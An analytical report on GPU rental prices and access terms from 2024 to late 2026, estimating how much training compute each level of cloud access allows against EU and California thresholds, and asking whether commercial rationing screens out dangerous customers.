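Cheah puts the cost of an H100 in a data centre at $50,000 or more, before electricity and cooling. Spread over five years, that is about $1.14 an hour, whether or not anyone rents the chip. The owner cannot sell an unused hour later, so its income depends on the price multiplied by the share of hours rented.

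An owner that charged $2.85 an hour and rented out a GPU half the time would earn about $1.43 for each hour it owned the chip. If it cut the price to $2 and rented the chip out 90 per cent of the time, it would earn $1.80, or 26 per cent more. Cheah observed that owners preferred to undercut the main providers and be sure of a customer.

Rental prices can also fall below the full cost of a GPU without driving sellers out of the market. Cheah calculated that anyone buying a new H100 would lose money over five years if the rental rate started below $1.65 and fell by half over that time, even if the chip was always rented. But a start-up that has prepaid for a cluster cannot get its money back by leaving the machines idle, so renting them out at almost any rate reduces its loss.

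The same pressure pushes owners to accept shorter contracts. A long contract protects the owner if rents fall, so customers avoid signing one when they expect rents to fall. At $2 per GPU per hour, an owner of 512 H100s who holds out for a one-year customer loses about $737,000 in rent for each month of waiting. Renting the cluster out for just two weeks of that month would bring in about $344,000.

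Minimum orders also become expensive if most customers want only eight to 32 GPUs to fine-tune models, because the owner of 512 has to divide its cluster or leave much of it idle. Many small customers take more work than one large customer, and a start-up whose business is AI models is unlikely to have a sales team for GPUs. Brokers and marketplaces can do that work by listing the machines, finding customers and sometimes running auctions.

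Finally, the customer's history matters less. A provider that signs a five-year contract has to consider whether the customer will last that long. A seller paid in advance for one week loses little if the customer then disappears, so it has less reason to ask for accounts, references or past bills. This is an inference from sellers' incentives, since there is little public evidence of how resellers checked their customers in 2024.

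### How far terms had loosened

Prices fell a long way before some sellers dropped their old conditions. In February 2024 the investor Nat Friedman launched gpulist.ai, a site where owners of GPU clusters advertise and customers contact them directly. Tom's Hardware's *'Craigslist for GPUs' launches amid crushing Nvidia AI GPU shortages* counted 13 listings the day after the site opened, at roughly $2 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Two were from a cluster that Friedman runs with fellow investor Daniel Gross, and the other 11 were from six outside sellers.

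Some of these sellers would rent for as little as one week, or as few as four GPUs. At the listed prices, four GPUs for a week would have cost about $1,300 to $2,400, which a student group or a small laboratory could afford. But three H100 listings had a minimum of 256 GPUs, and two others had minimums of 128 and 50. The owners of these larger clusters wanted commitments of 12 to 104 weeks. Renting 256 GPUs for 104 weeks would have cost around $10 million, about the price of buying the chips.

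By October, KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply but experts say no cause for panic* reported that companies renting out computing power were offering more flexible options. AI companies had previously committed to several nodes for a year at a time, but customers had become more varied and more careful about cost. Together with the February listings, this suggests that rental terms loosened over months after prices fell, though two reports are weak evidence for the exact length of the delay.

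The surplus only partly explains short rentals, since AWS introduced Capacity Blocks in 2023, when H100s were scarce. Some sellers also stayed inflexible when prices fell. According to Cheah, the established providers that had pushed three- to five-year contracts at $4 in 2023 were still pushing them in late 2024, at $2.85 or more. Much of the new flexibility came from resellers.

Large linked clusters also remained more expensive. Cheah expected them to cost at least $2.90 per GPU per hour because customers who needed one had no alternative. Voltage Park, a neocloud, already charged more for machines joined by InfiniBand, a fast network suited to training, than for those on ordinary Ethernet. At $2.90, our newcomer could have rented 1,000 GPUs for two weeks for about $974,000, compared with $672,000 at $2. It would also have had fewer sellers to choose from, because a reseller with 64 nodes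 could supply only about half of the cluster. Tom's Hardware did find offers on gpulist.ai that seemed to go up to 1,024 H100s.

### The hyperscalers kept refusing

In June 2025, when the Silicon Data index stood at $2.36, an Azure customer with a GPU quota of zero spent a week requesting ten T4 and A100 GPUs in three American regions. The online form failed each time, and support then closed the customer's requests within minutes without giving a reason. In *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, a Microsoft forum moderator suggested that an Enterprise Agreement, Microsoft's contract for large organisations, would improve the customer's chances because it "supports commercial relationship" with the company.

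The customer did not say how old the account was, and one case cannot establish Microsoft's policy. But it resembles other refusals from that year. Google turned down a student who wanted a single T4, and AWS turned down a researcher who wanted one small GPU machine. These customers all wanted chips older or smaller than the H100, while resellers elsewhere were cutting prices on much faster ones.

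A surplus at the neoclouds gave the hyperscalers little reason to change their quotas. When a start-up stopped using its H100s in another cloud, Microsoft gained no machines in its own data centres, and by October 2025 Azure was reportedly short of capacity in some regions. Quotas also limit a provider's losses from stolen payment cards and unpaid bills, so they remain useful when chips are cheap.

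When GPUs were plentiful, refusals by the large cloud providers mattered less. A customer that Azure, AWS and Google had all turned down could go to a marketplace, pay in advance and start work, as long as one seller was willing. The main exceptions were customers who depended on a particular cloud, such as a start-up with free credits that it could spend only on Azure.

This period ended in late 2025. That November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Hindustan Times, *Neural Dispatch*, 2025). The column questioned this claim because Nvidia's inventory of unsold goods had risen from about $10 billion to $19.8 billion in three months. Nvidia said it was preparing for future demand, and the shortage that followed supports this explanation.

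### Rents fall in November 2026

In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Server suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stock, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks.

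That figure comes from one unnamed person whose company probably rents GPUs. Cheah, speaking on the record two years after his essay, reported a smaller fall. He had just agreed leases of three to five years on two kinds of Blackwell chip at up to 20 per cent below the average October price. In Ornn's data, on-demand rents for the B200 fell by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. SemiAnalysis saw a similar decline, followed by a slight recovery. On-demand rates usually move more than contract rates, so a general fall of 30 to 40 per cent in multi-year contract rates would be surprising given these figures.

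NOWnews also cites a count from a GPU trading event held by the company Haight Street Compute, where 59 per cent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy. Because the count is of people rather than GPUs, one large buyer could have wanted more than all the sellers were offering. Without figures from earlier events, it is also hard to know whether sellers always outnumber buyers there.

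Some of those sellers were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had leased. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* also cited brokers who said that AI start-ups were quietly doing this. As in 2024, companies that had secured GPUs during a shortage may have ended up with too many.

In Asia, the surplus came from new American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, which left data centres there without customers they had counted on. Ronit Jain, head of the compute-trading start-up Liquid Compute, said in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* that neoclouds in the region were trying to sell their spare capacity to American customers. His company's index for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 about four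 weeks later. Jain called the extra supply temporary. A Goldman Sachs specialist quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) likewise described a "temporary chip glut" after owners put an unusual number of working B300 systems up for sale.

### SpaceX and the price of small clusters

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now earns more than half its revenue from renting out computing capacity, according to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*. Musk's AI business had built that capacity for its own models but reportedly used less than half of its Colossus data centre the year before. In November SpaceX cut its asking price for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12.

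The cut is large, but SpaceX started from an unusually high price. Even $10 is 39 per cent above Liquid Compute's rate for the B300. In CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, analysts at New Street Research argued that SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid, and that prices were not collapsing.

Musk offered another explanation, which IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* reported on 29 November. He said that rents for large, complete training clusters were rising, sometimes steeply, while rents for fewer than about 5,000 GPUs were falling. If he is right, our newcomer's 1,000 GPUs became cheaper in November while the clusters for the largest training runs became more expensive. That would match the premium on large clusters that Cheah saw in 2024.

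However, Musk is selling such clusters, and SpaceX's pricing is hard to reconcile with his claim. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s and that SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, against a market rate of $6.53. Neither company had confirmed that the lease would end. A seller with a scarce product would not normally offer a 23 per cent discount, although these chips are older and much newer ones are due in 2027.

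### A correction so far

On Nvidia's results call on 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that demand still exceeded supply, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. She also said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, were paying up to twice their original rate. Observer reported that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60 per cent since its introduction.

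Nvidia has an interest in this account because it sells the chips and helps finance some of the companies that buy them. "Up to twice" is only the top of a range, and some renewing customers may have signed their first contracts when H100s were cheap. But outside data support the B300 figure. Even after the November fall, Liquid Compute's rate of $7.19 was 58 per cent above its rate of $4.55 a year earlier.

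Other chips had also kept most of their gains. Ornn's rents for the B200 were still 48 per cent higher than in late August, Parekh notes, so the November drop had reversed only about a quarter of the rise since late August. Rents for the H200 had fallen 16 per cent from their recent peak. They had risen at least 143 per cent between January and late October, so a 16 per cent fall from that level would leave them at slightly more than double the January rate.

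Rents for the B300 had fallen furthest in Ornn's data, by 24 per cent since mid-October. Liquid Compute's data showed a fall of 7 per cent since the end of October. The different starting dates explain some of the gap, because rents were already falling during October, according to Jain.

Customers were still struggling to find machines. In *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, Greg Clark, a technology chief at the IT company GDT, told Kulp that capacity was "very difficult to find". Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reported on 1 December that GPU rents in India had risen 20 to 70 per cent in a year.

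In early December 2026 the GPU rental market was in a correction, with a surplus in parts of Asia. Rents had fallen for a few weeks from very high levels and were still far above those of a year before. In 2024 and 2025, by contrast, they fell for about two years, until a new H100 barely paid for itself. Another recent dip was short. H200 rents fell by about a quarter after a jump in late May and then climbed again, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*.

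The correction could still become a surplus. JPMorgan estimated in June that chip makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, 43 per cent more than in 2026. Anthropic and Google can end their SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice after an initial period, which could put a lot of capacity back on the market at once.

The neoclouds would also struggle to wait for better prices. They are spending far more cash than they earn, and their debts have risen sharply since the start of 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). Kulp reports that the data company Credit Benchmark puts a neocloud's chance of defaulting within a year at 4.8 per cent. A company with loan payments due each month has a stronger reason than a hyperscaler to accept any customer it can find.

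### Cheaper chips, but the same rules

The November reports describe lower prices and faster delivery, but none describes a provider relaxing an access rule. No known source describes Microsoft dropping its reported minimum of 1,000 Blackwell chips for a year, CoreWeave dropping its three-year term for smaller customers, or a hyperscaler raising the GPU quota of new accounts. Cheah got a lower price but still signed for at least three years. Mint found that growing start-ups in India were also accepting three-year contracts.

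Companies trying to pass on their leases may have let other customers avoid some of these rules. A customer who takes over the last eight months of another company's contract avoids the provider's minimum term and perhaps its credit check. But the reports do not include the number of completed deals or their conditions. Brokers such as Ornn were also arranging short contracts during the shortage, so their presence in November does not show that access had become easier.

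It may be too early to see a change. H100 rental prices had been falling for months when gpulist.ai opened in February 2024, but several of its sellers still required customers to rent at least 50 GPUs for at least 12 weeks.

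## How large a training run does each level of access allow?

Providers ration GPUs by number and by rental period, while the laws on frontier AI count FLOP. Four numbers convert one into the other:

training FLOP = number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the size of a training run. One is to count the operations that the model requires. The other is to multiply the number of GPUs, the training time in seconds, the chip's peak operations per second, and the fraction of that peak the developer achieves. The rental terms supply only the number of GPUs and the time.

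### From GPUs to FLOP

The peak speed of an H100 is about 990 trillion (9.9 × 10^14) FLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Nvidia lists twice that, 1,979 trillion, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in an earlier datasheet from Nvidia (2024), such figures assume "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation, and speeds are half as high without it. The lower figure applies here because developers do not ordinarily train large models with sparsity.

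No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *Estimation*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the typical speed of large runs at 30 to 50 per cent of peak. At 40 per cent, an H100 performs about 1.43 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. Multiplying that by the GPU-hours in a rental gives the size of the run.

The Blackwell row is based on an assumed peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about 2.3 times the H100's. This row is less certain than the others because Nvidia sells several versions of Blackwell with different speeds.

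| Access | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AWS account | None | 0 | 0 |
| One standard H100 machine | 8 H100s, 90 days | 17,280 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Largest Google Cloud calendar booking | 640 H200s, 90 days | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Largest single AWS Capacity Block | 512 H100s, 182 days | 2.2 million | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| AWS limit for one organisation | 2,048 H100s, 182 days | 8.9 million | 1.3 × 10^25 |
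| Microsoft's reported minimum order | 1,000 Blackwell chips, one year | 8.8 million | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Frontier-scale run | 32,500 H100s, 90 days | 70 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |

A customer with one machine is nowhere near the frontier, since its eight H100s would need about 1,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The next step up requires only money and an adequate limit on Capacity Blocks. The largest single block allows about 130 times as much computing as one machine does in 90 days.

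### Known models and legal thresholds

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP. It defines a separate class of large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, also used 10^26.

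The table below lists these thresholds alongside some well-known models and shows how long our newcomer's 1,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of peak, would take to match each one.

| Model or threshold | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 96 days |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 292 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 years |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 years |
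| California threshold | 10^26 | 8 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 40 years |

The figures for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, come from Epoch AI's list of very large models. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers now publish little about their training, so there may well be larger runs.

The figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, is an estimate of the number of operations used to train it. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens of training data, and then by six. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. Six times 37 billion active parameters times 14.8 trillion tokens is about 3.3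 × 10^24 operations.

That is almost exactly what the largest single Capacity Block allows, though the block falls somewhat short when compared by GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links, and the block supplies 2.24 million, or 80 per cent as many. A customer with 512 GPUs who was as efficient as DeepSeek would need about 227 days, and so would have to extend the 182-day booking by six or seven weeks. At the October price of $5.97 per GPU-hour, the original 182 days would cost about $13.4 million.

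DeepSeek trained on 2,048 GPUs and finished pre-training in less than two months. This is also AWS's limit for one organisation. An AWS customer could book the same number of GPUs for the same time, but they would be in four separate blocks that don't share a single network as DeepSeek's GPUs did.

Microsoft's reported minimum order of 1,000 Blackwell chips would provide about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP over a year, a third more than the estimate for GPT-4. The minimum turned away small customers, but it also required the customers Microsoft accepted to buy enough computing for what would have been the largest training run in early 2023.

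The comparison with GPT-4 is uncertain, however. Epoch AI bases its GPT-4 estimate on second-hand reports and uses it as an example of its "speculative" category, in which the true figure could be about 30 times higher or lower. The comparison also holds only if a Blackwell chip is at least 1.7 times as fast as an H100. The comparison with the EU threshold is more certain, because even 1,000 ordinary H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP within a year.

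Customers are unlikely to use a whole year's capacity on one run, since they also need GPUs for experiments and for serving users. To learn what a customer was doing, a provider would have to look at how the machines were used, because the minimum order only shows what the customer could do.

### What 10^26 FLOP costs

At 40 per cent of peak throughput, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. For the current price, this section uses the $2.74 per H100-hour reported in EconoTimes, which comes from an index that gives more weight to larger rentals.

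| Price per H100-hour | When customers paid it | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Surplus of 2025 | $14 million | $140 million |
| $2.74 | October 2026 | $19 million | $192 million |
| $8.00 | Peak of 2023 | $56 million | $561 million |

Epoch AI independently estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, a similar unit cost of roughly $2 an hour.

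For most customers, these prices limit the size of a training run before quotas do. If Krea, the image-generation start-up, had spent all of the $83 million it had raised on renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, it could have performed about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold and the GPT-4 estimate but less than half of a frontier-scale run. A university laboratory could afford far less computing.

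The same sum is small for the largest developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $192 million would cover less than two days of that spending. Epoch AI also puts OpenAI's total capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A 32,500-GPU cluster is about 2 per cent of that.

Companies that could raise $200 million but have no long relationship with a provider fall between these extremes. Commercial rationing could make the run more expensive for them. No published booking service offers 32,500 GPUs at once. At AWS, a cluster that size would take 64 Capacity Blocks of the largest size, but an organisation may hold only the equivalent of four. These companies would therefore have to negotiate a contract. If the provider insisted on a full year when the run needed only 90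 days, the bill at $2.74 per GPU-hour would rise from $192 million to about $780 million.

But a patient customer could avoid most of that increase by renting fewer GPUs for longer. A 10^26 run would take a year on about 8,000 H100s or about 3,500 Blackwell chips, and the latter is only three and a half times Microsoft's reported minimum order. Renting the Blackwell chips for that year at the $3.70 an hour that Krea eventually paid would cost about $114 million. The delay would matter a great deal to a company competing to sell AI models, but perhaps less to a customer with another purpose.

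Cost is therefore the main barrier to frontier-scale training, at least on rented machines. Contract terms are a smaller barrier. A default quota of zero hardly matters at this scale, because the provider raises it once the customer signs a contract.

A developer also needs to spend more than the rental bill for a single run. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, final runs made up about 10 per cent of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent at its rival MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

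If those shares held for our $192 million run, the whole project would cost between about $0.8 billion and $2 billion. The shares might not hold for a developer that copies methods proven elsewhere, since it can skip many experiments. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Legislators have also tried to define frontier models partly by cost. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. On H100s at $2 an hour, a 10^26 run would have met both conditions. On Blackwell chips at $3 an hour, the same run would have cost about $93 million and fallen outside the bill.

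### If the chips do less useful work

The 40 per cent assumption is probably slightly high. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1-405B, which implies about 35 per cent of peak when combined with Epoch AI's estimate of the model's total FLOP. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training also gives about 35 per cent. The figure for Grok 4 is 57 per cent, above the usual range, but Epoch AI relied on vague public statements by xAI, so either the FLOP or the GPU-hours could be wrong.

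Denain and Wu assume much less, 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on H800s, partly because those chips have slower links. They assume still lower shares for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The model has to generate many answers during this stage, which uses the chips less efficiently than processing training data does. As developers devote more of their training to reinforcement learning, a given cluster will yield fewer FLOP.

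| Share of peak | 512 H100s, 182 days | 1,000 Blackwell chips, one year | H100-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Cost at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 187 million | $512 million |
| 30% | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 94 million | $256 million |
| 40% | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 70 million | $192 million |
| 50% | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 56 million | $154 million |

An inefficient developer at 15 per cent pays more than three times as much for a 10^26 run as an excellent one at 50 per cent. This gap is nearly as large as the one between the lowest and highest H100 prices since 2023, so engineering skill is also a substantial barrier. At 30 per cent, Microsoft's minimum order barely matches the GPT-4 estimate, though it passes the EU threshold in every row.

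The estimate can also be too low. An H100 can perform twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of its training. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whatever the precision, so a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit could in theory get up to twice as many FLOP from the same rental, without a corresponding gain in what the model learned.

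### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts every rented hour as training, but developers spend some of that time testing the cluster, repairing faults and redoing work lost in crashes. They may also keep machines in reserve, as the operators of the 504-GPU cluster described earlier did with three of their 63 machines. Holding back three of the 64 machines in a Capacity Block would lower a customer's maximum from 3.2 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

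A failed run costs far more than that. A developer that has to start again halfway through training needs 50 per cent more GPU-hours, which would add $96 million to a $192 million run. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model during training, but a less experienced team should not count on being as lucky.

Slow links particularly affect customers who assemble a cluster from several bookings. Four Capacity Blocks could supply 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak performance. If poor connections between them cut that share to 20 per cent, the total would be 6.4 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. The table's figure for a whole organisation is therefore best read as an upper limit.

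These losses all make a given level of access less powerful than it looks. Fine-tuning makes it more powerful, because a customer can start from an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. DeepSeek's post-training, the stage that turned its raw model into a usable assistant, took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours. Eight H100s can supply 5,000 GPU-hours in 26 days.

Eight H100s could not repeat that work on DeepSeek-V3, because their combined memory is 640 gigabytes and the model's 671 billion parameters need 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. A customer would have to rent several machines or choose a smaller model. Either option is still thousands of times cheaper than a frontier-scale run, so quotas that prevent people from training a large model from scratch may do little to prevent them from modifying one.

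When a customer fine-tunes an existing model, the compute that the law counts can also be much larger than the compute the customer rents. Under SB 53, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model could therefore have more than 10^26 operations behind it when its latest developer rented only 64 GPUs for a week, which would look like a very small job to a provider counting only its own GPU-hours.

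Better algorithms further weaken the link between FLOP and ability. DeepSeek-V3 took about an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1-405B, yet *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges its performance to be similar or better. The paper attributes this to design changes such as activating only part of the model for each token, but notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek's total also excludes its earlier experiments and the development of R1, a separate model whose reasoning DeepSeek transferred to V3. Even if the true total was several times higher, it would still be well below Llama's.

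In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading 2024 models such as GPT-4o, yet its training used only a third of the FLOP that triggers the EU's presumption. A customer with DeepSeek's skills could have trained a model of that quality on one large Capacity Block, extended by six or seven weeks, without crossing either legal threshold.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a FLOP threshold as a first filter to select models for closer examination, with some way of updating it. The EU's law requires the Commission to amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Raising the threshold would spare regulators many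 models that are no longer exceptional, but it would also let efficient developers like DeepSeek use more compute without reaching it.

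## Does rationing stop the customers that a safety screen should stop?

The best argument for treating commercial rationing as a safety screen is that customers cannot get enough GPUs for a very large training run anonymously. A customer who wants to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s, which nobody can order through a web page. The customer has to negotiate with a provider's sales staff, who will not set aside more than $1 billion worth of machines for someone they cannot identify. At least one company therefore knows before training begins who wants the GPUs, how many they will get and who is paying, and it can refuse the order.

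### Why a large customer cannot stay unknown

Heim and colleagues argue that oversight through providers would affect few customers, because the relevant jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They also think a provider can probably use billing records and basic hardware measurements to tell whether a job is training a very large model and how much computing it has used, without reading the customer's code or data.

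A provider also keeps some control after the contract is signed, because a rented chip is useful to the customer only while the provider allows access. Egan and Heim contrast this with selling chips, where the exporter cannot take back a chip and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster that the seller never sees.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department (Heim and Egan, 2023), compares selling chips with renting access to them on four points: which countries get access, who the user is, what the user does, and whether the supplier can change the terms later. A chip seller controls little beyond the chip's first destination, while a cloud provider could have some control over all four.

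A refused customer might also have few other providers to turn to. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model.

This argument is convincing about identity, because an independent customer could hardly rent a frontier-scale cluster without some provider learning its name. But the provider also needs a reason to refuse, and a GPU salesperson mainly needs to know whether the customer will pay. Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies with airlines and banks, but those businesses check identities and turn some people away because the law requires it.

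According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot currently verify what kind of data a customer trains on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. A provider trying to judge whether a training run is dangerous would know its size but would have to rely on the customer for most other information.

The largest developers may not need an outside provider. Some run their own data centres, and others have exclusive partnerships with a hyperscaler. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover these cases too, so that a company cannot escape it by calling its computing internal. Commercial rationing has no such provision, and during the shortages the providers' own teams and closest partners were often the first to get GPUs.

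### Two numbers that providers do not publish

A useful screen refuses a larger share of dangerous customers than of harmless ones. If it refuses 60 per cent of both, the customers it refuses are no more likely to be dangerous than those it accepts, however many dangerous customers it stops. No provider appears to have published either share, so outsiders cannot test rationing this way with real data.

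Rationing could stop fewer dangerous customers than random refusals would. Suppose 1,000 companies ask for a very large cluster, ten of them are dangerous, and the provider refuses 603, mostly because they cannot pay. If dangerous projects of this size tend to have rich backers, perhaps only three of the ten are refused. Seven of the 397 customers admitted are then dangerous, or 1.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of applicants. Refusing 603 companies at random would have stopped about six of the ten.

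Rationing probably works better as a safety screen for small accounts, because fraud checks also catch some malicious customers. That advantage mostly disappears at frontier scale, where every serious applicant has money.

### Harmless customers who lose out

Students, academics and young companies are the harmless customers most likely to fail a commercial test. A student has no payment record. A laboratory with a two-year grant cannot sign a three-year contract, and a start-up may not know whether it will last that long.

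The refusals described earlier don't show how often this happens, because most come from forum posts, and customers who get the quota they request have little reason to post. The refused customers wanted little computing by frontier standards. Several had asked for a single GPU, and even the founder who wanted a cluster of nearly 1,000 would have needed years to complete a frontier-scale run.

Egan and Heim's proposed checks would not affect customers like these, because the checks apply only above a high compute threshold. If our university laboratory ran its 64 H100s for a year to study crop disease, it would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of a frontier-scale run. Microsoft's reported minimum order for Blackwell chips, by contrast, shut out the smallest users and admitted larger ones.

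Refusing small requests may also stop some malicious amateurs, who might want a few GPUs to modify an open-weight model. But an amateur whom AWS refuses can still get a few H100s from Parasail without giving a reason.

### Chinese universities on American clouds

It is also hard to judge risk from the type of customer. American export rules ban the sale of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, but for years they did not clearly prevent Chinese organisations from renting the same chips. Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reviewed more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases for the Reuters article *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals to access high-end*. They report that at least 11 state-linked organisations, several of them universities, had sought restricted American technology or cloud services.

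Four of the 11 named AWS as the provider, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through Yunda Technology on an AWS account with access to A100s and H100s. The documents did not specify the project. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing its own language model, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS but told Reuters it had not gone ahead.

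These are small sums. Shenzhen University's budget would have bought about 9,800 H100-hours at the $2.85 an hour that several providers charged in early 2024, enough for about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A frontier-scale run uses about 7,000 times as much compute.

A much bigger request came in March 2024, when a research institute in Suzhou, part of the University of Science and Technology of China, asked to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips are about as fast as 1,260 H100s. If they formed one cluster, they could perform about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than the estimated compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

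A company in Hefei had won the order by April, though Baptista and colleagues could not find out which cloud supplied the machines. In May the US government added the university to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. It cited quantum technology that could help China's military and the university's involvement in the country's nuclear programme. A provider that checked the list in April would not have found the university on it.

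Reuters reported that renting such chips through the cloud did not violate American rules at the time, and AWS said it complied with all applicable trade laws. Two former executives said that Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese customers at home and abroad. *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, by Osawa and Holmes, reported that Google Cloud and Azure offered Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

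### Whole clusters abroad

By 2025 Chinese companies were renting clusters large enough to train advanced models. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

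The largest deal involved ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), which also relays the Journal's reporting, says ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* adds that Nvidia had no objection and that Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. The Blackwell cluster was still only planned at that stage, though ByteDance had reportedly made the first payments.

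The table shows how long each cluster would take to reach 10^26 FLOP if its customer used every chip for one run at 40 per cent of peak speed. In practice, customers would also need chips to run experiments and serve users.

| Customer | Blackwell chips | Where | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 | Indonesia | 18 months | Tan |
| Tencent | 15,000 | Through a Japanese provider | 86 days | Tan |
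| ByteDance (planned) | 36,000 | Malaysia | 36 days | Reuters |

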